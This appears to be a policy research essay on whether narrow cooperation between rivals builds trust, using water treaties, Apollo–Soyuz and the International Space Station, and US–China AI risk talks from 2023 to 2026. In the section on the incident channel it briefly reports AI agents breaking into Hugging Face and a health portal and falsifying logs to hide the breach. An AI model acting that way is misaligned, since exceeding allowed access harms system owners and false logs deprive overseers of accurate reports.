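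For pairs in acute conflict, the association was still positive but no longer statistically significant. Water cooperation may still have an effect between enemies, because a small effect can be hard to detect in a small group. But the evidence for spillover is weakest for these pairs, and they are the ones for which governments need to seal cooperation off from the wider conflict. Other changes, such as the end of the Cold War or both countries becoming democracies, seemed to matter more than water cooperation.

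Case studies haven't settled the matter. Ide and Detges cite scholars who found that environmental cooperation improved tense relations, and others who looked at many of the same cases and found little effect. *The many voices of environmental cooperation* (Peters, 2025) examines 30 years of such cooperation in the Middle East and argues that it contributes to "ongoing and nonlinear processes of peace" even during violence. That may be true, but it's difficult to say what evidence would count against it, because a nonlinear process is consistent with relations either improving or collapsing.

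### Friendlier states cooperate more

Even if cooperation is strongly associated with later peace, it may not be the cause, because states that are already becoming friendlier are more likely to cooperate.

To see how large this problem could be, imagine 1,000 pairs of rivals. Relations are already improving in 200 of them. Half of these pairs sign a water agreement, and 30 per cent reconcile within five years, whether or not they signed. Relations aren't improving in the other 800 pairs. Of these, 10 per cent sign and 5 per cent reconcile, again whether or not they signed.

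| | Signed an agreement | Didn't sign |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs whose relations were improving | 100 | 100 |
| Other pairs | 80 | 720 |
| Pairs that reconciled | 34 | 66 |
| Share that reconciled | 19% | 8% |

The pairs that signed are more than twice as likely to reconcile, even though the agreements in this example have no effect. Checking that the agreement came before the reconciliation wouldn't reveal the mistake, because relations improved before both. Researchers can try to measure that improvement and allow for it, but much of it happens in private conversations.

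Detges and Ide (2019) acknowledge in *International Water Cooperation Opens the Door to Peacemaking* that water cooperation may be a cause of better relations or merely a sign that states want them, and suggest that it is "a bit of both". Water is an easy subject for governments that have already decided to talk, because it is less sensitive than borders and both sides can gain.

Ide found that agreements work only when reconciliation has already begun. The agreements may help to secure a fragile improvement, or the rivals might have reconciled without them. A better test would be to study rivals that had to cooperate for reasons unrelated to their politics, such as a sudden flood. India and Pakistan come fairly close, because they share a river system that neither could ignore. They kept their water treaty through three wars and still didn't reconcile.

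### From Apollo–Soyuz to the space station

In the early years of the space age, American officials hoped cooperation in space would lead to better understanding elsewhere, while Soviet officials replied that other issues, especially disarmament, had to come first. By the early 1970s, both governments wanted détente, a general easing of Cold War tension. In May 1972 they signed an agreement that included a joint flight. President Nixon hoped it would help thaw the Cold War, according to Astronomy's *50 years since the ‘Handshake in Space’*.

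On 17 July 1975, an American Apollo spacecraft docked with a Soviet Soyuz about 225 kilometres above the Earth. Over two days, the crews visited each other and carried out five joint experiments, while millions of people watched on live television. Critics called the project a "250 million dollar handshake". It cost the United States $214 million, not counting a spacecraft and rocket worth $100 million left over from the moon programme.

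When the spacecraft landed, Brezhnev said that the relaxation of tensions and better relations had "created the conditions" for the Apollo–Soyuz flight. He expected it to lead to more scientific cooperation, but he described the flight as a result of détente rather than a cause of it.

At first, the flight led to more plans for joint work in space. In May 1977 the two governments renewed their space agreement for five years, and NASA and the Soviet Academy began studying a flight in which an American space shuttle would visit a Soviet Salyut station. Their working groups assumed it might happen in 1981. They also considered an international space platform.

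The plans didn't last long. By 1978 the two governments were quarrelling over human rights, and the White House was asking whether being seen as a partner in another expensive joint mission served American interests. It gradually dropped the shuttle project. The Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan in 1979. After the Polish government declared martial law in December 1981, the United States let the space agreement expire when it came up for renewal in 1982.

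Apollo–Soyuz didn't restrain military competition in space either. Around the time of the joint flight, the Soviet Union was starting a second phase of anti-satellite weapons tests. In 1985 the Office of Technology Assessment concluded that good relations had usually led to cooperation in space, but found little evidence that cooperation had led to détente. It also noted that people disagreed about whether relations would have been worse without the flight.

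Functionalists could say that seven years was too short a trial, especially for a project that put two crews together for only two days. Astronomy's *Apollo-Soyuz mission* reports that the flight now gets credit for helping lead to later American missions to the Russian station Mir and to the International Space Station. If so, the habit of cooperation did spread, but only from one space project to another, and only after the Cold War had ended for other reasons.

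The International Space Station has tested the idea for much longer. The United States and its allies invited Russia to join in 1993 to engage a former enemy as well as to save money. Russians and Americans have now lived there together for almost 26 years, during which Russia has fought Georgia, annexed Crimea and launched a full-scale invasion of Ukraine.

If long cooperation on a sealed-off project reliably built wider trust, it should have done so between Russia and its partners on the International Space Station. Relations might have been even worse without the station, though, and nobody should expect a space station to prevent a war. The narrower aim of keeping Russian rocket scientists in work may have gone better, since it required salaries rather than trust.

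### Uses that don't require trust

Sealed-off cooperation can be worth having even if it never builds wider trust, partly for the information it provides. The Soviet space programme was so secretive that joint work gave American scientists a better picture of the whole programme, not only the parts they worked on. The Office of Technology Assessment cited an estimate that about 90 per cent of the scientific and technical information the United States received from the Soviets came through official exchanges.

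Knowing more about the other side is different from trusting it. An American scientist who visits a Soviet laboratory may learn that the Soviets are ahead, or that they are hiding something, and come home more suspicious, but the visit still makes a dangerous misjudgement less likely.

France started its space cooperation with the Soviet Union mainly for political purposes, but by the 1980s French planners valued it more for the science and for keeping a line to Moscow open. They chose projects with as little political content as possible. They also avoided dramatic interruptions when the Soviets did something France disliked, because they thought the benefits of cooperation were worth more than a symbolic protest.

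Keeping cooperation going also prepares governments to work together when relations improve. Officials at NASA and elsewhere told the Office of Technology Assessment that cooperation was easier to end than to restart. In the 1980s, Israel and Jordan held secret talks about water while they were formally at war. When peace negotiations in the early 1990s got stuck on other subjects, negotiators often turned to water to keep making progress, and could draw on a history of working together.

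Turkey and Syria had a similar advantage in the early 2000s. When their leaders decided to improve relations, they could call on academics and civil society groups that had worked on water for years. The leaders also used a planned "Friendship Dam" on the Orontes river to show they were serious. Ide thinks such earlier contacts are one reason environmental cooperation sometimes helps reconciliation.

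These examples support a more modest version of spillover, in which sealed-off cooperation helps leaders succeed once they have decided to make peace for other reasons. The benefit depends on a thaw in relations that the cooperation can't produce and that may not last. The Syrian civil war ended the cooperation with Turkey after 2011.

### Respectability and harder talks

Some critics think sealed-off cooperation does harm because it makes an aggressive government look respectable. The Office of Technology Assessment reported this complaint about Apollo–Soyuz, which appeared to present the Soviet Union as America's technological equal. American reports had described the Soyuz as technically primitive, but the Soviet press said American specialists admired its "high technical qualities". The Soviet press also implied that Marxism had put the Soviet Union ahead in space. Roscosmos used the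 International Space Station similarly in July 2022, when its cosmonauts posed with the flags of Russian-backed separatists in Ukraine.

Another worry was that friendly pictures would make Americans less wary. There is little evidence that they did, since the White House was already turning against further joint missions within three years of the handshake.

How much cooperation adds to a rival's respectability probably depends on how visible it is. A televised handshake in orbit can be excellent propaganda, unlike a monthly exchange of weather data. Leaders and voters are also more likely to notice the handshake, which gives it a better chance of building wider trust. So a government that keeps cooperation quiet to avoid honouring its rival also makes it less likely that any trust will spread to the people who decide about the conflict.

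Cooperation may also replace harder talks. Ide and Detges mention critics who think environmental projects can depoliticize a conflict by treating a dispute over land or power as a technical problem. Ide sees an advantage in this, because people in a bitter conflict may agree to discuss water when they won't discuss anything else. In the United States, some supporters of space cooperation openly wanted it to replace something harder. The resolution Congress passed in 1984 originally described joint projects in space "as an Alternative to a Space Arms Race".

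The record of the 1970s shows little sign that narrow cooperation replaced wider negotiations. The United States and the Soviet Union signed the space agreement in the same week as their first agreements limiting strategic arms, and they kept negotiating SALT II while they prepared for Apollo–Soyuz. Israeli and Jordanian negotiators also used the issue of water to keep their peace talks moving.

Easy cooperation is more likely to replace hard talks when both concern the same danger. A government could plausibly claim that a hotline makes nuclear talks unnecessary, but not that a joint space flight does. The PIR Center made a similar claim in 2023 about the nuclear risk reduction centres.

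## US–China AI risk talks, 2023 to 2026

Since 2023 the United States and China have tried to cooperate on the risks of AI while competing to build it. The dangers they might discuss include AI systems that break into computer networks without being told to, terrorists who get hold of powerful models, and a malfunction that one side mistakes for an attack. In three years of on-and-off contact, the two countries have held a meeting in Geneva, reached an understanding about nuclear weapons and promised to warn each other of serious incidents.

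### Geneva, May 2024

President Biden and Xi Jinping agreed to the talks when they met near San Francisco in November 2023, while they were still repairing relations after China's 2022 suspensions. Washington had tightened its export controls on advanced AI chips a month earlier, so the two governments were in a serious dispute over AI before they began to discuss its risks.

US and Chinese officials met in Geneva on 14 May 2024. According to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*, the White House National Security Council and the State Department led the American side. The foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania led the Chinese side, supported by the ministries for science and industry, the state economic planner and the internet regulator.

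Both governments called the discussion constructive, but they issued no joint statement and agreed on no projects. The Americans raised the misuse of AI, including by China, without giving details. The Chinese wanted the United Nations at the centre of global AI governance, which the Americans didn't endorse. According to a Chinese account in the Bulgarian newspaper 24 Chasa, Beijing also objected to American "restrictions" on its AI sector, which Geopolitechs takes to include the chip controls.

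Export controls came up in Geneva, but apparently only as a complaint. There is no sign that China made further talks depend on getting more chips, which would have been linkage.

On the day of the meeting, Biden also announced a 100 per cent tariff on Chinese electric cars, a modest shock. The talks went ahead, neither side seems to have used them as leverage, and nothing outside them changed. This is weak evidence that the talks were kept separate from the wider conflict, because the delegations were already in Geneva and neither side had much to withhold at a first meeting with no planned results.

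According to Geopolitechs, Washington treated the AI talks as a specialised channel for managing risk, while Beijing saw them more as a way to steady the whole relationship, much as it had seen the climate talks that it suspended in 2022. A government that values talks mainly for their effect on the relationship has less reason to continue them once the relationship fails.

### An understanding about nuclear weapons

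At their last meeting, in Lima in November 2024, Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control over decisions to use nuclear weapons. According to Geopolitechs, this was the first time the two countries' leaders had formally ruled out letting AI decide on a nuclear strike.

Four months earlier, Beijing had put off nuclear arms control talks because of American arms sales to Taiwan. Xi was evidently still willing to discuss nuclear weapons as an AI problem. The understanding passes the test better than the Geneva talks did, because the dispute over Taiwan that had stopped the arms control talks didn't prevent it.

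However, the understanding did little to build trust, because it didn't require much of either government. China didn't have to disclose how many missiles it had, and neither government had shown any wish to let a computer start a nuclear war. The leaders announced no inspections and no definition of human control.

*China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*, from the newsletter AI Safety in China, credits the Geneva meeting with producing the understanding. Geneva may have helped, but there were six months of other diplomacy between the meeting and the understanding. The newsletter quotes Sun Chenghao, a scholar at Tsinghua University in Beijing, who wants to extend the understanding to Britain, France and Russia and work out detailed rules for assessing risk. He considers a total ban on AI in nuclear command systems unrealistic. If he is right, the difficult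 question is how much a computer may filter and recommend before the human decision-maker is only approving its choice.

### Two years without talks

The two governments agreed to hold a second round of the Geneva talks, but it never took place. AI Safety in China calls what followed a "two year freeze".

The talks lapsed without anyone announcing a suspension. Donald Trump returned to office in January 2025, and many people expected him to restart them, but Geopolitechs found his administration lukewarm about the talks and much more interested in controlling China's access to chips and computing power. The two countries then fought a trade war, which briefly pushed tariffs above 100 per cent, until Trump and Xi reached a truce in Busan, South Korea, that autumn.

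The AI talks did not continue through the trade war, the most severe shock they have faced. The trade war may not have ended them, because a new president might have dropped his predecessor's project anyway. The talks had no treaty or secretariat, so either government could end them by doing nothing. Their lapse also caused no visible problems, whereas a lapse in cooperation on the International Space Station would have.

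Interest returned in 2026. At Davos in January, Zhao Hai of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences called for official talks to resume. At the Munich Security Conference in February, former Chinese vice foreign minister Fu Ying urged cooperation on catastrophic AI risks. That spring, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described Mythos, a new model from the American company Anthropic, as a "step function jump" in power. Researchers at a leading Chinese foreign policy institute pointed to Mythos as a sign of how fast AI was advancing.

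When the talks restarted, the truce had already improved relations, and the leaders were planning several meetings and needed things to agree on. The talks may have restarted for these reasons rather than from fear of a shared danger. Fear would have been a more encouraging cause because it could sustain the talks in a crisis.

### The Beijing summit, May 2026

The US and China quarreled repeatedly in the weeks before Trump's visit to Beijing. Axios' *Trump aims to defy gravity with Beijing friendship summit* (2026) lists American sanctions on three Chinese firms whose satellite images had helped Iran strike US forces, and on several Chinese refineries that bought Iranian oil. In a memo, the White House had also accused Chinese entities of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal advanced AI from American companies.

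Trump went anyway, from 13 to 15 May. On 19 May, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman said the two leaders had agreed to start a government-to-government dialogue on AI.

The Americans were less definite. The White House hadn't formally announced the dialogue when Geopolitechs wrote about it, and Trump told Fox News that it was hard to agree on guardrails "when we are competing with each other". But Bessent called the planned AI talks one of the summit's three most important achievements and said they could start within four to eight weeks. He said they would aim to keep powerful models away from non-state actors, a term that covers terrorists and criminal gangs.

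That would have meant mid-July at the latest, but on 21 July the dialogue was still only a plan, according to a Reuters report cited by Asia Times (2026). Chinese state media and commentators claimed that Washington wanted the dialogue because China was gaining the upper hand in AI, having just formed AI partnerships with 28 countries.

The two governments also described the summit differently. Both said they wanted "strategic stability", but Liu (2026) argued in *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing* that they meant different things by it. Washington advertised a set of deals, while Beijing advertised a doctrine for the relationship. Geopolitechs had seen a similar difference in Geneva two years earlier.

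### The Treasury takes over

On 20 September, four days before Xi was due at the White House, Bessent and the US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, met the Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng at JPMorgan Chase's headquarters in New York. The trade truce, due to expire on 10 November, was at the top of the agenda, according to Al Jazeera's *US, China open high-level talks ahead of Trump-Xi summit* (2026). Washington was also pressing China to supply more rare-earth magnets and other critical minerals.

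Chinese and US officials also discussed AI at the same meeting. eNCA's *US seeks 'AI dialogue' with China* (2026) reported that they had discussed a channel for AI concerns, and their leaders announced it within the week. The discussion was therefore more important than China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) suggests, since that Xinhua report is mostly about trade and mentions AI in a single sentence at the end.

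Security officials and diplomats ran the American side of the talks in 2024. In 2026, Bessent has spoken for the United States at almost every stage, and he has held the talks with the same Chinese official who negotiates on tariffs.

This has some advantages, because Trump listens to Bessent and trade was the part of the relationship that both leaders were working hardest to protect. The National Security Council and the State Department couldn't get a second round of the Geneva talks, whereas Bessent got agreement on a channel within a few months.

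This arrangement also makes linkage much easier. When the same few people negotiate AI warnings, tariffs and minerals in the same room, they can trade one for another even if they didn't plan to. If the trade talks collapse, the meetings on AI may stop too. In July, a source familiar with Bessent's talks told Axios that the United States had raised its complaints about Chinese measures "within their trade and economic channel", and that further escalation by China would have consequences (Axios' *Bessent sets stage for Xi visit in high-level China talk* (2026)). Spagnolo's case for separating issues relied on giving each one to an agency that couldn't coordinate with the others, but the 2026 arrangement gives several issues to the same negotiators.

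The Treasury also imposes sanctions, including those on the Chinese refineries that spring, so Bessent is responsible for some of the hostility that would have to be kept out of the AI risk talks.

### What the two governments announced in September

The White House published its account of the Washington summit late on 25 September, and the Chinese foreign ministry followed the next day with an eight-point consensus. The table uses the White House wording in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) and the Chinese position in Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*

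| | White House | Chinese foreign ministry |
|---|---|---|
| Dialogue | "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on risks and benefits | Dialogue on AI risks and benefits |
| Next round | By November 2026 | November 2026 |
| Channel | For SI incidents | For AI-related incidents |
| Name of the technology | Both countries agreed to say "super intelligence" | China "respects the US side's wording" |

The two accounts differ only on the name. Both governments spoke of a "next" round, which suggests they counted the New York discussion as part of the dialogue. They packaged the AI channel with tariff cuts on $30 billion of goods in each direction. Separately, they agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026).

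Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, found it unclear what kind of incident would justify using the channel or what each side would tell the other. Events that summer gave some idea of what might qualify. Nearly 700 AI agents built with OpenAI's models were supposed to be taking part in a safety exercise, but they broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and falsified logs to try to hide the breach. Australia later said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal.

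In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the technology policy specialist Paul Triolo suggested that an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to computers in either country would be a likely reason for one government to warn the other. Each government would first have to make its own AI companies report serious incidents. The two would then have to agree on how serious an incident must be to warrant a warning, and would probably need technical staff to handle the messages. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected the governments to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital.

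The nearest precedent is probably the Russian and US practice of notifying each other before missile tests, which continued during the war in Ukraine. A government takes a greater risk by sending an AI warning, because it may reveal how capable its companies' models are and how badly those companies have secured them. A missile launch is also easy to detect, whereas a government could often keep quiet about an AI accident and hope nobody traced it. Triolo thought the channel could be useful in tense periods, but that its survival would depend on how well the two sides protected sensitive information.

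Trump's remarks were discouraging. Before the summit he said he wanted to leave superintelligence "exactly where it is", according to Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026). He later told reporters that the leaders hadn't spent much time on the subject and that the Chinese wanted to stop American progress, as the Emirati newspaper Al Bayan reported. If he believes that, he may treat even a sensible Chinese safety proposal as an attempt to slow the United States down.

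### The chip rule

Bessent gave the fullest American description of the dialogue on 10 November, in a speech to the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York. He said it would protect both countries from shared risks and prevent misunderstandings. He also said he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release (quoted in Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue*, 2026). In May he had spoken mainly of keeping models from non-state actors, so the agenda had widened. The November speech also covered tariff cuts, farm purchases and investment, according to Head Topics' *Scott Bessent Previews US-China AI Dialogue Ahead of Shenzhen Talks* (2026).

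Six days later, the US Commerce Department issued rules restricting Chinese companies' remote access to the most advanced AI chips. American export controls already stopped these companies from buying the chips, but they could rent time on them in data centres in other countries. China's foreign and commerce ministries objected, and the commerce ministry threatened countermeasures if the two sides couldn't resolve the matter.

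*Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*, a Bloomberg report in The Straits Times, says the Treasury and the State Department helped to draft the curbs. So the department running the AI talks also helped to write a rule that could have ended them, three days before the leaders were due to meet. The Americans may have been confident that Beijing would keep the talks separate from the curbs, or they may not have thought much about it.

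This shock was more relevant to the talks than a tariff on cars, because it concerned the technology under discussion. A Chinese official could reasonably have asked why China should discuss AI safety with a government that was trying to stop it from building AI.

### Shenzhen, November 2026

Xi responded warmly, meeting Trump at the airport on 18 November in Shenzhen, where China was hosting the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit. Ng (2026), in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, reported that Xi hadn't met any foreign leader at the airport before then since he took power in 2012.

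When the two men talked the next day, Xi said they should work together to guard against AI safety risks and keep AI under human control, according to Xinhua's account in Global Times (2026). The Chinese government also said that both sides had promised more cooperation on AI. There is no public sign that it made this cooperation conditional on the chip rule, which stayed in place. Judged by the four questions, the talks continued after a shock, nobody visibly used them as leverage, and they changed nothing outside the talks themselves.

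The two governments had promised another round of the AI dialogue by November, and VOA reported that it would probably take place during or around the summit. It isn't clear whether officials held a session separate from the leaders' meeting. The Korea Times had understood the promise to mean the leaders' meeting itself, in which case Trump and Xi kept it by raising the subject. By contrast, China's commerce ministry announced that the Board of Trade, created to manage tariff cuts, had held its first meeting by video on 13 November. The board and the AI dialogue both date from the May summit.

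### A claim about military decisions

On 20 November, Bessent told CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed in Shenzhen that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI. He added that AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions".

If accurate, this goes well beyond the 2024 understanding, which covered only nuclear weapons. But the agreement did not appear in any written statement after the talks, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. The Chinese account includes only Xi's general remark about human control, which he had also made in Washington in September. Beijing doesn't appear to have confirmed anything about military decisions. Trump told reporters that he and Xi had agreed on some "joint guardrails", according to *Trump And Xi Agreed AI 'Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous'* (Frudd, 2026). Neither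 government had explained how the agreement would work when *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) covered it on 28 November.

Even Bessent's version is vague. He spoke first of "any" military decision and then of "major" actions, and in a war the difference could be thousands of decisions a day. Requiring a human to be "involved" is also weaker than requiring human control, since an officer who approves a list of targets every thirty seconds would count as involved.

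CNBC asked Bessent how the United States could cooperate with China while trying to win the AI race. He said the two were very different matters. The United States had to stay ahead, he said, partly because Chinese models were "dangerous" and people were using them for cyberattacks. But he said "there's nothing to do with competition" in an agreement to keep a human involved in launching major military operations (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026).

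This is about as clear a statement of compartmentalization as any official has made about AI. It is more convincing for nuclear launches than for the rest of warfare, where an agreement to wait for human decisions is closely tied to military competition. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that China's armed forces want AI to decide and act faster than their enemies. The United States has similar ambitions, and its secretary of war, Pete Hegseth, announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command in September. Waiting for a human takes time, so an army that secretly stops waiting gains an advantage over one that keeps its promise. As in the prisoner's dilemma, the temptation to cheat is large, and the other side would find cheating hard to detect because it happens inside a computer.

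Bessent's complaint about cyberattacks shows a similar difficulty. The new channel is meant for incidents such as an AI system attacking foreign computers, but Bessent cited such attacks as a reason to beat China.

### Why surviving the chip rule proves little

When both leaders want calm, most forms of cooperation survive a dispute, whether or not anyone has kept them separate from it. In Shenzhen, Xi also praised joint work on drugs, illegal migration and online fraud. The Board of Trade also survived the chip rule, even though it exists for bargaining and is not insulated from the trade dispute.

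Both leaders had good reasons to keep relations calm. They wanted to preserve the truce, which they had extended to 10 January 2027. Trump also wanted China to buy more from American farmers after his party's losses in the midterm elections. Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist at the bank Natixis, told Bloomberg that Trump was "Xi's best option". She said officials in Beijing thought divisions within Trump's administration were driving the new curbs, which gave them a reason to stay close to the president rather than punish him.

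The earlier shocks fit the same pattern.

| Shock | What the leaders wanted | What happened to the AI talks |
|---|---|---|
| US tariff on electric cars, May 2024 | Steadier relations | Went ahead the same day |
| Trade war, 2025 | Confrontation, until the truce | None took place |
| Sanctions and accusations of AI theft, spring 2026 | A successful summit | Leaders agreed to start a new dialogue |
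| Chip rule, November 2026 | To preserve the truce | Leaders promised more cooperation |

The talks continued whenever the leaders wanted calm and lapsed the one time they didn't, as one would expect if nothing protected the talks from the wider conflict. But the change of president in 2025 might have interrupted even well-protected talks, so the record doesn't rule out that these had some protection.

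When both leaders want calm, the AI talks' survival after a new chip rule is only weak evidence that they are properly sealed off from the wider conflict. Suppose, for illustration, that an observer starts with a 50 per cent belief that the talks are sealed off. Sealed talks might have a 95 per cent chance of surviving the rule and unsealed talks a 90 per cent chance, so survival should raise that belief only to 51 per cent. If the leaders were set on confrontation, the chances might be 80 and 20 per cent, and survival would raise the belief to 80 per cent.

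A harder test may come soon. Trump and Xi plan to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami on 14 and 15 December, less than four weeks before the truce expires, and they still have to settle the tariff cuts. Relations are already more tense. Sky News Arabia reports that American agencies have warned companies that they could lose their assets under new Chinese regulations if they comply with US sanctions or export controls, and that China's commerce ministry responded by accusing Washington of double standards. Washington also says China hasn't kept its promise on rare minerals, though Beijing has extended its suspension of some export restrictions until January.

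A new US Congress also takes office that month, and Democrats have signalled they will press for stricter controls on AI chips. Trump told Xi in Shenzhen that they would never have a problem as long as the two of them were in charge, and Trump has two years left in office.

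## Whether AI risk talks should be sealed off, and how

Former officials, columnists and researchers have suggested ways to make the AI talks between Washington and Beijing depend less on the two leaders' wish for calm. They disagree mostly about whether American chips should be part of the bargain.

### Keeping chips out of the bargain

Thorbecke (2026) argued for full separation in a Bloomberg column, *The Art of (Not) Making an AI Safety Deal With China*. She wrote that the talks "must be insulated from the rest of the US-China economic contest", and that neither government should trade chip sales or tariff truces for safety promises. She doesn't expect the two to trust each other, but she wants each to learn what the other fears about AI and how it is responding, so that neither can use suspicion as an excuse to speed up.

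In *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, McGuire also argues for keeping export controls off the agenda, because he expects Beijing to use the talks to seek access to American technology. He led policy on AI and China in Biden's National Security Council, and says the United States sent technical experts to Geneva in 2024 while China sent diplomats who complained about the chip controls. He would limit the dialogue to safety while closing every loophole in the controls. He puts China about eight months behind in AI and thinks stricter controls could widen the gap to eighteen months or two years. He expects that a China that far behind would fear American AI, and would therefore want limits and keep to them.

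McGuire's plan excludes chips from the negotiations but still uses them as pressure, so Beijing is unlikely to see the talks as separate from the wider conflict. His prediction also fits poorly with the nuclear record. China was far behind the United States in nuclear weapons for decades and never agreed to cap its arsenal. Kimmel, a former American diplomat who studied the talks for the research organisation GovAI, notes that China now seems to be racing for nuclear parity instead of negotiating from a weaker position.

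The AI company Anthropic supports stricter controls too. According to the news site Domino Theory, Anthropic argued in a policy memo that if Chinese models caught up, companies in both countries would rush out products with less testing. Anthropic competes with the Chinese companies, so it also has a commercial interest in the controls.

By contrast, Sebastian Mallaby, a journalist and fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, thinks Washington should consider loosening the chip controls in return for a safety pact. He told The Wire China that the controls were "an act of aggression" and hadn't stopped China from building powerful AI. Singer (2026), in *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation*, wants Washington to refuse any such "chips for safety" deal. He thinks China now has its own reasons to take extreme risks seriously, and points out that Shanghai AI Lab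 has developed tests for them.

Offering a rival something in return for attending talks makes sense only if the rival would otherwise stay away, and McGuire says Beijing has long wanted this dialogue. Mallaby's deal would therefore have to secure something harder to get, such as a promise not to release a dangerous model.

*AI Dialogue with China*, from the free-market R Street Institute, supports talks and does not object to hotlines, but opposes any binding agreement. It cites two earlier treaties as warnings. In 1922, five naval powers agreed to limit their battleships, and by the time Japan left the system in 1934, the others had spent years planning their fleets around the limits. In 1972, the Soviet Union signed the treaty banning biological weapons, then secretly built one of the largest bioweapons programmes in history. R Street thinks an AI deal would be at least as easy to break,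 because nobody can measure AI the way inspectors measured ships' tonnage.

MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, propose talks in which officials and technical experts describe the risks they see and the tests they use, without negotiating. Each government would then do what it thought sensible. The paper calls this approach "parallel," a word it takes from Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment. Its model is the 2024 understanding on keeping humans in control of nuclear weapons. MacCarthy and Schonander think each government wanted this anyway and negotiated only over when and how to announce it.

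A commitment that doesn't depend on the other side's behaviour is easy to protect from a wider conflict, but it adds little to what each government would have done alone.

### Beijing's view of the whole relationship

Western observers often say that Beijing wants the talks mainly to steady the whole relationship, and Chinese scholars' statements partly support this. After the November summit, Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) quoted He Weiwen of the Center for China and Globalization, who called economic ties an anchor for the relationship. He said the two sides had to manage their differences over the new chip rule to keep relations from deteriorating further, and that Washington should take concrete steps to undo the harm. Wu Xinbo of Fudan University said that Taiwan bears directly on strategic stability.

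Neither scholar made the AI talks conditional on chips or Taiwan, but both described a single relationship in which trouble in one part affects the rest, much as Wang Yi did with his metaphor of the oasis and the desert. They were speaking to a state newspaper, so they probably stayed close to official policy.

Xi came closer to accepting separation. He said in Shenzhen that the two sides should manage disagreements they couldn't yet resolve to keep conflicts from escalating. The Straits Times took this as a reference to the chip rule. But he was defending the relationship as a whole, not the AI talks in particular.

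Beijing also has its own reason to want a boundary. Thorbecke reports that Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster, warned that safety talks could become another attempt to contain China's technology. Chinese officials may also be wary of the Cold War precedent that Americans often cite. In Townhall's *Trump Has the Cards for an AI Deal With China*, an American visitor to Beijing recalls a Chinese counterpart replying "That did not end well for the Soviet Union" when the visitor mentioned the superpowers' nuclear coordination.

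So sealing off the talks would require commitments from both governments. MacCarthy and Schonander ask China to stop using safety talks to attack the export controls, and the United States to promise not to use safety as another way of holding back Chinese models.

### AI as the danger and the prize

The main difficulty is that AI is both the shared danger and the thing the two countries are competing to build. By contrast, no country gains an advantage simply by emitting the most carbon dioxide. A government that explains what its most dangerous model can do also tells its rival how advanced the model is, and one that delays a model to test it may fall behind. Washington uses the export controls to stay ahead, but McGuire and Anthropic also defend them as a safety measure.

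Settling the wider dispute would reduce some of the dangers of AI but not others. If the two countries made peace over trade and Taiwan tomorrow, a terrorist could still use a model to design a pathogen, and an AI agent could still escape from a test. Governments can reasonably keep those dangers separate from the conflict. Peace would do much more to reduce the risks of military AI, and it would ease the pressure to release models early. Some of that pressure would remain because American companies also race each other, and Thorbecke thinks that race creates the fiercest pressure.

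### Whether the older devices carry over

The Antarctic Treaty took away the reward for building new bases, most of which were worth little except as evidence of ownership. No legal clause can do the same for more powerful AI models, because they are useful as soon as a company finishes them.

The part of Article IV that protected existing legal positions could carry over to AI talks. The two governments could agree that nothing either says in the talks counts as accepting the chip controls or giving them up. They could also agree that reporting an incident is not an admission of legal liability. Otherwise, a government might keep quiet for fear of a compensation claim.

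The United States and China depend on each other, but this does less to discourage them from cutting each other off than mutual dependence does on the space station. McGuire expects China to produce only about 2 per cent as much AI computing power as American firms this year, so Chinese companies need American chips, while the United States wants Chinese magnets and minerals. A space station partner that withheld its engines would lose the station too, whereas a country that withholds chips or magnets loses some sales and hurts its rival, which is often the purpose.

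Both countries are also trying to escape this dependence. Nvidia's H200 is the most advanced chip that China can buy under licence, but Bessent told CNBC, in the interview AsiaOne covered, that Chinese customers have ordered few of them because they are trying to build their own.

Open-source software is a little more like the station, because companies and hospitals in both countries use the same free code. When an AI model finds a flaw in it, everyone who runs that code is exposed. Kimmel asked seven former American officials who had taken part in dialogues with China to rate twelve possible topics for AI talks. They gave only two a better than even chance of meaningful progress: using new models to repair flaws in open-source software, and nuclear risk. But each country can repair its own computers, so either could manage if the other stopped cooperating.

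The Arctic Council's solution, a ban on military subjects, would exclude much of what the two leaders have discussed, including their 2024 understanding on nuclear weapons. The governments could instead have civilian officials handle accidents and crime while the armed forces handle weapons, but a real incident might not fit that division. If an AI system broke into a Chinese power grid, Beijing would first want to know whether Washington had sent it, because that would determine whether the incident was military. The researcher Christopher LaRoche, quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, thinks it is unclear how either government would convince the other that it wasn't attacking.

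Leaving out other contentious subjects would create similar gaps. MacCarthy and Schonander oppose Washington using the talks to press for limits on open models, which anyone can download and modify. Almost all Chinese models are open, so Beijing would see such pressure as an attack on its industry. Excluding the subject is sensible diplomacy, but in May Bessent said the talks were meant to keep powerful models away from terrorists and criminals, who can download open models too.

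### What rivals can share without helping each other

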